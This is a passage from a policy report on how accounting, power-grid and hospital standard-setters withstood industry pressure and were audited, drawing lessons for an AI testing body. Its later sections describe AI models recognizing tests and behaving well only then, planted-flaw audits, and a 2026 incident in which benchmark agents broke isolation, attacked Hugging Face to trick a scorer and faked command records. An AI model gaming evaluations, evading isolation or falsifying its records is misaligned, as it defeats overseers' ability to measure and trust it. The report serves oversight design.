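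For rules, Thomas's combination of FERC's and the SEC's powers seems about right. The supervisor could order a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the body failed to produce an adequate one. Any edits it made to a rule would have to stay within the body's legal remit, and it would first have to ask for public comments and give reasons that a court could review. It would also help to give the supervisor a deadline, such as 60 days to approve or reject a rule, after which the body could ask a court to force a decision. Otherwise, the supervisor could block a rule by never replying.

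## What happened when members fought a standard

A company that loses an argument with a standard-setter can complain to Congress, the press or the standard-setter's overseer. Four disputes over accounting, power grid and hospital standards show how well the standard-setters' governance withstood such complaints.

### Stock options as an expense, 1993 to 2004

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy the company's shares later at a price fixed today. If the fixed price is $20 and the shares rise to $50, an employee with 1,000 options can make $30,000. Under a 1972 rule, a company that fixed the price at the current share price normally recorded no cost, even though the options were valuable. In June 1993 FASB proposed that companies estimate what options were worth on the day they granted them and deduct that amount from profits.

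Technology companies said the change would ruin their best way of attracting staff. Opponents organized a rally in Silicon Valley. A memo for the rally, reproduced in the SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options*, blamed "7 FASB Bureaucrats." The six largest accounting firms wrote a joint letter of concern, and FASB received more than 700 letters, most of them hostile. Senator Joe Lieberman introduced a bill to overturn the proposal. According to a memo by McCormick (1993), *S.1175 to overturn FASB's stock option ruling*, he conceded that the proposal might be defensible as accounting theory but argued that it would hurt job creation.

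In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a nonbinding resolution urging FASB to keep the old accounting treatment (ProPublica's *Senate Vote 98*). In the previous roll call, it had voted 94 to 2 for a resolution on protecting accounting principles (ProPublica's *Senate Vote 97*). At least 82 senators must have voted for both.

FASB's members worried more about Lieberman's legislation than about the resolution. The bill would have let companies ignore the stock option standard and required the SEC to review every later FASB standard, with a second round of public comment, before the standard took effect. In the SEC Historical Society's *Interview with Dennis Beresford* (2011), Beresford, who chaired FASB at the time, recalls that five of the seven members expected the bill to pass and thought it would leave no reason for FASB to exist.

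In December 1994, the board gave up on requiring companies to count options as an expense. Its 1995 standard encouraged them to do so, but let them keep the old method if they disclosed in a footnote what their profits would have been with options expensed. In the standard, FASB (1995) admitted that it had chosen this solution to end a divisive debate and did not think it was the best accounting. Two members dissented. They agreed with the others about the accounting, but did not accept that a threat to private standard-setting justified backing down. FASB needed five votes at the time, so a third dissent would have blocked the standard, including the footnote requirement.

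FASB had full-time members and an open process, but neither these nor its overseer, the SEC, protected it from a bill that would have taken away its authority. The SEC's chair, Arthur Levitt, told the board he could no longer support it. He later called urging FASB to back off "the biggest mistake I made," according to CFO magazine. Beresford says the board already had the votes to retreat before Levitt withdrew his support. But he also remembers the trustees as sensitive to complaints from business, so the members had few allies whether or not Levitt changed the outcome.

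The companies then targeted the trustees. The Financial Executives Institute, which represented corporate finance chiefs, made proposals that the SEC saw as an attempt to put the trustees under companies' control. Levitt responded with his 1996 demand for more public-minded trustees and threatened to withdraw the SEC's recognition of FASB's standards if the trustees refused, as the SEC Historical Society recounts. The SEC succeeded in defending FASB this time, though it had earlier failed to defend one of the board's standards.

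FASB took up stock options again in March 2003 and met much of the same opposition. In July 2004 the House voted 312 to 111 for a bill that would have limited the expense to options held by a company's top five officers. IAS Plus' *US House overwhelmingly approves stock options legislation* (2004) notes that the bill would also have delayed the change by at least a year and left share price volatility out of the calculation. Excluding volatility would have made options look cheaper, because an option is worth more when the share price moves a lot.

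Companies had a lot at stake. By one outside estimate, counting stock options as an expense would have cut the profits of S&P 500 companies by about 19% in 2002 and 8% in 2003, according to Accounting Today's *FASB stock comp rule ends decade-old debate*.

This time FASB went ahead, and in December 2004 it voted unanimously to require companies to record the expense. The House bill never became law. Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, called the bill "political interference," according to the Associated Press article *House votes to block stock options change* (2004), and Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan also opposed it.

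FASB had far more support than in 1994. The SEC backed it throughout, and large accounting firms such as Ernst & Young had changed sides. FASB (2004) counted about 750 public companies that were already recording the expense or had announced plans to. The scandals at Enron and elsewhere had made it harder to defend an accounting method that made profits look higher.

### Fair value in the financial crisis, 2009

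In early 2009, banks held mortgage securities that few people wanted to buy. Accounting rules required the banks to record many of them at roughly their market price, and the resulting losses reduced the capital that banks needed to meet regulators' requirements. Banks argued that the prices reflected panic and that the rules were making the crisis worse.

At a House subcommittee hearing on March 12, the chair, Paul Kanjorski, said he had previously opposed congressional interference with specific accounting rules, but that Congress could no longer ignore how this one deepened a downturn (*Opening Statement of Congressman Paul E. Kanjorski*, 2009). FASB's chair, Robert Herz, replied that it was not the job of accounting standards to dampen such effects (IAS Plus, *FASB chairman's comments on mark-to-market*, 2009). Lawmakers warned that Congress would step in if FASB did not act. Herz told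 them that new guidance could be ready in three weeks, according to *Changing fair value*, an account of the hearing by MACPA, an accountants' association.

FASB published its proposals on March 17 and took comments until April 1, as Financial Executives International (2009) reported. It voted on April 2, three weeks after the hearing.

The most disputed change concerned securities with losses that were more than temporary. Suppose a bank paid $100 for a bond that would now sell for $60, and the bank expects to lose $10 of the promised payments. Under the old rule, it deducted the full $40 from its profits. Under the new one, it deducted only $10 if it did not plan to sell the bond and probably would not have to. The other $30 went into a separate category of losses outside profit. The balance sheet still showed the bond at $60, but bank regulators at the time generally ignored bond losses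 in that category when they measured a bank's capital.

Investor groups objected, including the CFA Institute, which represents investment analysts, and FASB's own committee of investor advisers. FASB adopted the change by three votes to two. One dissenter, Marc Siegel, feared that banks would report fewer losses. The other, Thomas Linsmeier, accused his colleagues of changing accounting rules to solve a problem that belonged to bank regulators, according to Treasury & Risk's *Fair Value Twist* (2009).

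The timetable is the best evidence that FASB yielded. A congressional hearing prompted the schedule, and FASB allowed fifteen days for comment, the shortest period its procedures normally permitted. Financial Executives International's *FASB Votes To Issue Final Guidance On Fair Value, OTTI, Disclosures* (2009) reports that even Larry Smith, who voted for the change, said he had wondered whether the board should proceed "in response to Bob's visit to Washington." He decided that the change was an improvement anyway.

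There is also a reasonable case for the change. An investor may want to know how much of a loss comes from borrowers who won't pay and how much from a market with no buyers. The new rule separated the two, kept the total visible and required banks to explain how they had divided it. Herz said FASB had contacted forty investors in financial institutions and most supported the split. But FASB had chosen whom to contact, so this was not a neutral survey.

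FASB also resisted part of the pressure. A companion proposal would have had banks presume that sales in inactive markets were distressed, making low prices easier to disregard. After reading the comments, FASB dropped that presumption and confirmed that banks still had to estimate the price in an orderly sale under current conditions. An accounting committee that had opposed the proposal welcomed the clarification, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *FASB Approves New Mark-to-Market Guidance* (2009).

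Congress determined how fast FASB acted. Whether it also changed the substance is less clear, because an SEC study had already recommended improvements before the hearing. Two weeks of comments was very little time to test a change to how banks everywhere report losses. FASB's staff evidently thought the new rules might need fixing, because their review of the first banks to adopt them was due to start in early May, before the rules became compulsory.

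Several of FASB's safeguards did not prevent this. Its members worked full-time, its money came from a compulsory fee, and its trustees had discussed the short schedule and found that it met the minimum. The trustees' 2008 decision to shrink the board and let its chair set the agenda may even have made FASB easier to pressure, though nobody knows how two more members would have voted.

### Protecting substations and power plants

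On April 16, 2013, attackers cut communication cables near the Metcalf substation outside San Jose, California, then shot at its transformers and knocked out 17. The utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but the attack showed how easily a few people with rifles could damage equipment that takes months to replace. NERC had no mandatory standard for protecting substations from such an attack.

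FERC issued no order for almost 11 months after the attack. In February 2014 its former chair, Jon Wellinghoff, described the attack in a series of press interviews, and four senators wrote to FERC and NERC to ask whether the grid was safe. On March 7 FERC ordered NERC to submit a standard within 90 days. The law firm Van Ness Feldman links the order to the press coverage and public concern. FERC wanted owners to identify their critical sites, assess the threats to each, and write and carry out a protection plan. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Develop Reliability Standards to Address Physical Security* (2014) notes that FERC did not want a single approach for every site.

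NERC supported the order and planned to shorten its usual drafting and voting periods, according to Van Ness Feldman. It submitted the standard in May, ahead of the deadline.

The sharpest disagreement came afterwards, over who decides which substations are critical. In July FERC (2014) proposed to approve the standard but order two changes. One would have let government authorities add substations to a utility's list or remove them. The standard counted a substation as critical if its loss could cause "widespread instability," and the other change would have deleted "widespread." FERC feared the word was vague enough to let utilities leave out important sites.

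Industry groups opposed giving government a say over the lists, and FERC dropped the idea. FERC (2014) issued the final rule that November and required only one change, on the word "widespread." So FERC got its standard quickly, while utilities still made the first decision about which sites it covered, subject to an outside check.

The standard was also narrow. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to about 45,000 customers. The standard didn't cover those substations, because losing them could not destabilize the wider grid. FERC asked NERC to review the scope, and NERC concluded the following spring that the standard did not need to cover more sites.

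Rules requiring power plants to prepare for winter took far longer. In February 2011, freezing weather disabled plants in Texas and the Southwest and led to rolling blackouts. Investigators from FERC and NERC recommended better protection against the cold, but NERC responded with voluntary guidance, and FERC did not order a standard. Plants failed in the cold again in January 2018. The next year, investigators suggested a mandatory standard as one possible remedy, and NERC began work on one.

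NERC had not finished its new requirements when a much worse freeze hit Texas in February 2021. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and more than 200 died. NERC's trustees adopted the requirements that June, and FERC approved them in August. Plant owners did not have to prepare plans for cold weather under them until April 2023, 12 years after the 2011 blackouts.

A tougher standard on freeze protection took even longer. FERC approved a first version in February 2023. NERC's trustees pushed through a revision under Section 321, and FERC approved it in September 2025.

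FERC's deadline is the most obvious reason for the difference, though the winter rules were also a harder task. The substation standard covered a small number of sites and let owners design their own protection. Winter rules affect many power plants, some old, whose owners may not be able to recover the cost of insulation and heaters from customers. A 90-day order in 2011 might have produced only a weak rule. But even the modest 2021 rule, which mainly required a plan and some training, could have been in force ten years earlier.

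### Keeping hospital inspection reports private

In April 2017 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, proposed making accreditors publish their inspection reports on hospitals and other facilities. Accreditors would have had to post each final report on their websites within 90 days of giving it to the facility, along with the facility's plan for fixing the faults. The proposal, quoted in AAPC's *Don't Share Survey Results Publicly, Accrediting Body Urges CMS*, covered three years of reports, including those from follow-up visits and complaint investigations.

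Dozens of accreditors and facilities asked CMS to drop its plan to make accreditors' inspection reports public, according to HealthExec's *Hospitals strongly oppose CMS move to make AO reports public*. The Joint Commission argued that publication would damage cooperation between inspectors and hospitals and so lead to "increased patient harm and lower quality," ProPublica's *Accreditors Can Keep Their Hospital Inspection Reports Secret, Feds Decide* reported. It also said that an inspection report did not measure a hospital's quality.

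Publishing reports could plausibly reduce cooperation, because a nurse may be less willing to point out a problem if it will appear online under the hospital's name. But the objectors were the organizations that publication would embarrass, and hospitals already have reasons to hide problems from someone who can withdraw their accreditation. Patients may also misread a report, but that doesn't mean they would be better off without it.

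CMS withdrew the proposal on August 2. It said that making accreditors publish their reports might look like an attempt to get around the secrecy rule in the Medicare law, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *CMS drops proposal to make survey reports public* (2017). In *A Disappointing Setback For Health Care Transparency* (2017), Leah Binder blamed lobbying by special interests. She runs the Leapfrog Group, which publishes hospital safety ratings and has long campaigned for disclosure.

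The law had not changed between April and August, so CMS could have noticed the obstacle before it made the proposal. Some commenters had questioned whether the plan was legal. They may have alerted CMS to a real mistake, given it a respectable reason to drop an unpopular plan, or both. The public record doesn't show which.

Despite its power over accreditors, CMS could not safely order them to publish their inspection findings under the existing statute. In August it said that it was still committed to letting patients see those findings and would give the proposal further thought (Becker's ASC Review's *CMS withdraws proposal that would have made accreditation reports public*). Any new attempt would face the same legal objection unless Congress changed the law.

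### Which safeguards made a difference

The table treats the two stock option fights and the two grid standards separately, because they ended differently.

| Contest | Compulsory funding | Full-time rule-makers | What the overseer did | Public alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock options, 1993–95 | No | Yes | The SEC's chair withdrew his support | Little on FASB's side | Footnote instead of an expense |
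| Stock options, 2003–04 | Yes | Yes | The SEC backed FASB | Enron, which favored a tougher rule | Expense required |
| Fair value, 2009 | Yes | Yes | An SEC official joined FASB in promising quick action | Bank failures, which favored a looser rule | Rule loosened |
| Substation security, 2013–14 | Yes | No | FERC set a 90-day deadline | Metcalf, after press coverage | Standard adopted, with utilities listing their own sites |
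| Winter readiness, 2011–21 | Yes | No | FERC did not order a standard after the 2011 blackouts | Blackouts in 2011 and 2021 | Voluntary guidance for ten years |
| Hospital inspection reports, 2017 | Does not apply | Does not apply | CMS made the proposal, then withdrew it | Little | Reports stayed private |

Congress created a compulsory fee to fund FASB between the board's defeat in 1995 and its win in 2004. The fee may not explain the win, because Enron and the big accounting firms' change of heart also came in those years. The fee did not prevent the retreat of 2009. Nor would it have removed the main threat in 1994, because Beresford says the board feared legislation, "pure and simple," and does not mention losing donations. He also warned in 2003 that the fee could make FASB more vulnerable to Washington, since the SEC could make trouble over its budget. The fee does protect FASB from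 companies that stop paying, but that didn't happen in any of these disputes.

FASB had full-time board members in every one of these fights, so their full-time status can't explain why it won some and lost others. It may explain why some members were willing to dissent. James Leisenring in 1995 and Linsmeier in 2009 had no employer in the industry to worry about when they publicly accused their colleagues of giving in. Their dissents did not change the outcome, but they left a public record that the retreats had been about more than accounting.

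A deadline from a higher authority seems to best explain the speed of the substation standard. FERC's order sped up a tougher rule, but pressure from the House subcommittee sped up a looser one. It therefore matters who can set the deadline and whether the standard-setter has time to hear from the people the rule would hurt.

A public scandal can help a standard-setter, but not always. Alarm about misleading accounts helped FASB in 2004, while alarm about failing banks hurt it in 2009. The Metcalf attack had little effect on policy until reporters wrote about it. The 2011 blackouts did not lead to a mandatory winter standard, so a visible failure isn't enough unless the overseer acts on it.

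FASB has also won without a scandal or a compulsory fee. In the late 1980s it worked on a standard that would make companies record the cost of the health care they had promised to retired staff. Companies such as General Motors had been leaving huge debts of this kind out of their accounts, and many fought the change. In 1989 the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, was so worried about FASB's projects that it asked the SEC to set up a body to oversee FASB. When someone questioned through the SEC whether FASB had followed its own procedures, FASB laid out binders that covered most of a conference table. FASB issued the standard. Beresford recalls that the head of General Electric later told the board it had been right, though he is describing his own success. The clearest difference from the stock option fight is that Congress did not come close to taking away FASB's authority.

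Four disputes can't show how much each safeguard contributes, especially since several safeguards changed at once. These disputes are also famous because they were public. If a standard-setter quietly drops a proposal after a few phone calls, there may be no vote or hearing to study, so standard-setters could be backing down more often than these cases suggest.

These cases show that counting formal vetoes would miss most of the pressure on FASB. By 2003 the SEC had officially overridden FASB only once in 30 years, over accounting for oil and gas exploration. Lieberman's legislation never passed, the Senate's 1994 resolution had no legal force, and the 2009 hearing produced no law. FASB changed course anyway because its members believed Congress might act.

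An AI testing body would face the same kind of threat. A developer that objected to a test could tell Congress that the test would slow American companies and help China, just as technology companies warned that the stock option rule would destroy jobs. The body couldn't stop Congress from passing a law, but it could make it harder for a test weakened in a hurry to stay weakened. Its charter could say that any change that weakens a test, if made with less than 60 days' notice, expires after six months unless the board adopts it again after a full comment period. The board could still act within weeks in an emergency like 2009, but it would have to defend the change again after the emergency had passed.

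An AI testing body could also build support for a test before making it compulsory. The 750 companies that had accepted the stock option expense made it difficult to argue in 2004 that the rule was unworkable. If two or three of the six frontier developers had already used a test voluntarily and published the results, the others would find it harder to tell Congress that no company could operate under it.

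## Checking whether the checker works

A strict standard does little good if inspectors fail to notice when members break it. Outsiders can't tell from a high pass rate whether the inspections are lenient or the hospitals are good, and most hospital inspection reports are still secret. The surest way to find out is to have someone else inspect the same place and compare the results.

### How Medicare counts a miss

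Medicare used to check accreditors through validation surveys. State inspectors fully reinspected a hospital within 60 days of the accreditor's inspection, without knowing what the accreditor had found, to see what it had missed. CMS set the number of these surveys for each accreditor based on how many facilities it accredited and how much money was available. In fiscal year 2019, states reinspected 99 of 3,332 accredited hospitals, or 3%, according to the CMS rule that also limits consulting, *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026).

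Medicare calculated a disparity rate, the share of rechecked hospitals where the accreditor had missed at least one serious deficiency. A deficiency is serious if it substantially limits a hospital's ability to provide adequate care or harms patients' health and safety. Medicare counted a deficiency as missed if the state found it, the accreditor had not reported it, and it had probably existed when the accreditor visited.

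In fiscal year 2019 the disparity rate for general hospitals was 42%, five percentage points lower than the year before. The sample had only 99 hospitals, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 33% to 52%, and the improvement may have been chance. The rate was 46% for small rural hospitals, 34% for outpatient surgery centers and 8% for home health agencies. According to Plunkett's *2020 Report to Congress*, the problems accreditors missed were mostly with buildings, fire safety, infection control and patients' rights.

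Those are the latest rates from a normal year. The pandemic shrank the sample in 2020, and CMS then suspended the repeat inspections and never resumed them. Its most recent report, *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), covers fiscal year 2021, when CMS did none. The next one will cover 2022 to 2024, according to *A summary of the CMS report to congress* (Brady, 2025). The best public evidence on how much hospital accreditors miss is therefore about seven years old.

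The disparity rate also doesn't reflect how many serious deficiencies an accreditor misses at a hospital. Missing five counts the same as missing one, and lesser deficiencies don't count at all.

The disparity rate also depends on how good the hospitals are. Suppose states recheck 100 hospitals for each of two accreditors. Sixty of the first accreditor's hospitals have a serious problem, and it catches 40 of them. Only ten of the second accreditor's hospitals have one, and it catches none. The disparity rate is 20% for the first and 10% for the second, so the second looks twice as good even though it caught nothing.

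Medicare also treats the state inspectors' findings as correct, but those inspectors can miss deficiencies. In 1979 GAO found the states' hospital inspections unreliable compared with the Joint Commission's. State inspectors had overlooked many significant deficiencies and judged similar ones differently. GAO also reported in 2011 that states had not systematically included some long-term care hospitals in the sample.

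### What the Joint Commission missed

In July 2004, GAO reported on 500 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission that state inspectors had rechecked between 2000 and 2002. The inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 of them, and GAO reported that the Commission had failed to identify 123 of those hospitals. According to AAPC, the Commission had missed 169 of the 241 individual deficiencies. About half of the missed deficiencies (87) concerned the hospital's physical environment, including fire safety. Others, such as poor infection control, were closer to patient care.

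The Commission's president, Dennis O'Leary, called the findings misleading. He told American Medical News (2004) that the hospitals had met 98% of Medicare's requirements and that GAO had studied an inspection process the Commission had since replaced.

O'Leary's 98% and GAO's 78% come from the same inspections:

| What the figure measures | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements that hospitals met, out of all those the states checked | About 10,760 of 11,000 | 98% |
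| Hospitals the Commission failed to flag, out of all those rechecked | 123 of 500 | 25% |
| Hospitals it failed to flag, out of those with a serious deficiency | 123 of 157 | 78% |
| Serious deficiencies it missed, out of all those the states found | 169 of 241 | 70% |

The 98% figure is reassuring about the hospitals, but it is almost no evidence of how well the inspectors do their job. An inspector who passed every hospital on every requirement without visiting any of them would also have been right about 98% of the time.

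Medicare's disparity rate is closest to the 25% figure, which makes the Commission look much better than the 78% figure does. GAO recommended that CMS change how it measured the rate, but in 2019 CMS was still dividing by the total number of hospitals rechecked.

O'Leary's point about the new process was fair in 2004. Later results don't suggest the problem went away, since the rate for all hospital accreditors was 42% in 2019. But that doesn't prove inspections got worse, because state inspectors may have become stricter or Medicare's requirements harder to meet.

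### Whether patients did better

A repeat inspection can't reveal a danger that neither inspector looks for. In 1999 the health department's inspector general concluded that the Commission's inspections reduced risk but were unlikely to detect patterns of poor care or doctors with questionable skills, according to California Healthline's *HOSPITAL OVERSIGHT*. Patient outcomes are another way to judge inspectors.

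*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) compared patient outcomes at 3,337 accredited hospitals with those at 1,063 hospitals that state agencies inspected instead. It used the records of about 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over who had been admitted for one of 15 common medical conditions or six common kinds of surgery.

| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
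|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in medical readmissions met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher, at 3.4 stars compared with 3.2. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission had about the same death and readmission rates as those accredited by other organizations.

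A difference of 0.4 percentage points is four fewer deaths per 1,000 medical patients, which would matter a great deal if accreditation caused it. But the study was observational. Hospitals choose who inspects them, and those that choose the state tend to be smaller and more rural. Lam and colleagues adjusted for differences like these, but they could not adjust for everything, such as how well managers run a hospital.

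The study also compared two kinds of inspection and had no uninspected group. Its results would look much the same whether both kinds prevent many deaths or neither prevents any. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether inspection works, and somewhat better evidence that patients gain little from one kind of inspector over the other.

### Watching inspectors instead of repeating their work

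Accreditors and hospitals had long disliked the repeat inspections. In 2024, CMS proposed keeping them and adding a second method, but most commenters on that part of the plan wanted CMS to phase out or drop the repeat inspections. They argued that a hospital can change in 60 days, so the second team may find a problem that wasn't there during the first inspection. They also said that two full inspections within two months burdened hospitals.

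CMS agreed, and from June 2027 its rules will provide only for direct observation, in which government observers accompany the accreditor's team. The observers report a "process disparity rate," the share of Medicare's conditions that the team should have examined but didn't. If the team examined 75 out of 100 conditions, the rate is 25%.

Watching inspectors work can show why they miss problems, while a repeat inspection would show only that they missed them. In 30 trial observations in 2018 and 2019, observers saw some teams stick to a strict timetable even when a problem needed more time. Some relied on yes-or-no questions, which can miss subtle problems that run through a whole hospital. Others took a hospital's word that it complied and didn't check its records.

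But the new rate measures effort more than accuracy. A team that examined all 100 conditions and misjudged 30 of them would score a perfect 0%. The observers might notice the mistakes and tell CMS, but the rate would not include them.

Inspectors may also work harder when someone is watching. CMS worried that accreditors would send their best people, and it says the trials eased that concern because the same inspectors rarely reappeared. That doesn't show whether ordinary inspectors were more careful than usual. Under the rule, observers should arrive unannounced, but CMS admits it may not always enforce this because the two teams have to coordinate their travel.

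CMS will also publish a correction plan when an accreditor performs badly, which gives outsiders new information. But it has given up its only regular measure of what accreditors miss, largely at the accreditors' request. It could have kept a few repeat inspections and done them within days of the originals to reduce the timing problem.

### How FERC reviews NERC, and accountants review a standard

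Every five years, FERC reviews NERC, starting with a report that NERC writes about itself. FERC's regulations require the report to explain how NERC still meets its certification conditions, assess each regional entity, and respond to suggestions from utilities and others. FERC then takes public comments and can order improvements. This review can expose slow procedures or poor supervision, but it doesn't show how many violations NERC's inspectors overlooked. Each year, FERC and NERC staff also recheck a sample of minor violations that the regional entities have already closed. This smaller exercise comes closer to checking the inspectors' work, but it can't catch violations that nobody recorded.

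FASB's parent foundation used to review major standards some years after they took effect, using staff who did not work for FASB. The staff asked whether a standard gave investors useful information and whether it cost more than expected. In 2014 they concluded that the stock option standard had achieved its purpose, though companies found parts of it hard to apply. FASB simplified some of those parts in 2016. FASB now does these reviews itself, and it finished reviewing its revenue standard in 2024. Its staff know the subject better than an outside team would, but they have more reason to defend their own work.

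An AI testing body needs this kind of review as well as repeat tests. Testers could apply a method perfectly, and a second team could reproduce their results exactly, even if those results were unrelated to how dangerous the model is.

### Too few AI models for a reliable miss rate

Suppose a second team retests ten frontier models and finds that the first team missed a serious danger in two of them. The observed miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with that result) is about 3% to 56%, so the first team could be very good or very bad at finding serious dangers. If inspectors missed problems at 100 of 500 hospitals, the observed rate would also be 20%, but the interval would be only about 17% to 24%.

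Even if the second team found no misses in ten models, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31%. Waiting for more models would take years, and by then both the tests and the testers would have changed.

One solution is to plant flaws. A separate team could take an existing model and train it to misbehave in a particular way, such as weakening the security of any code it writes for banks. The team would then mix the altered model with normal ones and see whether the testers found the problem. With 50 planted flaws and ten misses, the interval would narrow to about 10% to 34%. The normal models would show how often testers raise false alarms.

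Anthropic has tried something similar. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, failed. One model and four teams are too few to establish a miss rate, but the result suggests that planted flaws can also show how much access testers need.

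Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so a tester's score on them is only a rough guide to how well it finds natural flaws. Testers could also learn to recognize one team's style, so several teams should build the planted flaws. Where possible, these flaws should be harmless stand-ins for the real danger.

Blind retests, in which a second team tests the same model, check whether the first team missed naturally occurring flaws. The second team would get the same access as the first but would not see its results until it had written its own report. A public authority should randomly select the models to retest, because a developer would probably volunteer its safest one. Researchers in Gujarat similarly had a random sample of pollution readings remeasured. With about ten retests, the miss rate would be too uncertain to publish as a grade, but each disagreement between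 the teams would still be worth investigating.

### When a model recognizes the test

Hospitals can prepare for an inspection if they know when it is coming. CMS (2026) found that some accreditors gave facilities advance notice or let them choose periods when no inspection would take place. An AI model might detect a test without any warning, from cues such as a company's suspiciously tidy files, emails that all date from the same afternoon, or a task that resembles a published benchmark. If these cues lead it to behave well, even an honest evaluator will report good behavior that may not continue in real use.

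Suppose a model would misbehave in one out of every 100 real tasks, but it recognizes 90% of test tasks and always behaves well in those. If an evaluator runs 1,000 tests, the model mistakes only 100 of them for real tasks, so the evaluator sees about one case of misbehavior instead of ten and reports a rate of 0.1% instead of 1%. Running 100,000 tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about ten times too low. A blind retest by a second team would probably give the same result, because the model would recognize most of those tests too.

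Evaluators can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test, though it may do so without writing that down. They can also build tests from real work and compare a model's behavior in tests with records of its behavior in ordinary use. If a model never deletes files without permission in tests but does so once a week at the company that built it, the tests are missing something. Developers hold those records, so a testing body would need a right to see them, with customers' private information removed.

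A model can also mislead evaluators by tampering with the evidence. A model did this on a small scale during a serious incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they try to break into software using a specified flaw. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

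METR investigated by agreement with OpenAI, not by order of a public authority. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms with unusual openness. The agreement, reached on July 29, limited the investigation to seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had previously suggested, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behavior.

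OpenAI also set the dates METR could investigate, June 26 to July 13. METR could not investigate the agents' use of unauthorized message boards during training, which had been going on since May, or their compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They read messages the agents had sent and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice and gave them far more data after they pointed out gaps.

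The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the activity because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. These steps may have been a sensible precaution, but they kept the investigators from rerunning the model to see what would have changed its behavior.

METR took no payment from OpenAI. It used about $400,000 in free computing credit because there was far too much material for three people to read.

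METR could describe the scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report contained more than 100. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They admit they were aware that a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, but they stand by their conclusions.

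The investigators were able to check some of what OpenAI gave them. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that their records included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any testing body could use this simple technique to find out whether a developer has handed over a complete set of records.

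It was harder to know whether the records were accurate. In at least 7% of them, agents had faked the result of a command, so the record did not match what the agent did. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but they could not rule out more convincing fakes. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents mostly seemed to be trying to fool the scorer and rarely to deceive humans.

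The weakest part of the method was its reliance on an AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the reading. The same model accounted for about 5% of the attackers. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model was deliberately lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. A second model from a different developer, working separately on a sample of the same records, would have been a useful check.

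Readers of the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* disagreed about how valuable the investigation was. One called the team far too small and the questions far too narrow. Another argued that the report was not independent at all, because OpenAI could edit it and the investigators depend on OpenAI for future access. That reader wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board. Others replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice, and that their report was much better than having only the company's own account.

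The last group seems right about this report. METR uncovered a lot, including a fault in the test itself. ExploitGym estimates that around 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, which gives agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. A retest on the same benchmark might never have revealed that. But the critics seem right about the system, because OpenAI could have refused to allow the investigation.

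According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. An AI testing body with legal powers could open an investigation itself, choose the dates and questions, and require the developer to preserve a secure copy of the model for reviewers to test. It should also ask what earlier tests of the model had concluded and why they had not predicted the incident, which was not among METR's seven questions. Someone other than the original testers would have to answer this.

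## Judging the AI testing bodies proposed in 2026

During 2026, AI companies, the White House, members of Congress and several states proposed outside checks on frontier AI. Some of the plans would create one industry body, others would license several private verifiers, and one only asks companies to hire an auditor. The record of FASB, NERC and the hospital accreditors suggests eight questions to ask about each plan, with "yes" as the safer answer every time:

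1. Do different organizations decide how much danger is acceptable, test the models and punish developers?
2. Do people with no tie to the developers hold a clear majority on the board?
3. Can board members keep their seats after angering a developer or a president?
4. Do developers have to pay, and do enough companies share the bill that none can starve the body?
5. Does someone other than the developer pick the tester?
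6. Can the body adopt a standard that its members oppose?
7. Does a public authority oversee the body, under rules that limit its power?
8. Does an outsider check what the testers miss?

### Two versions of a FINRA for AI

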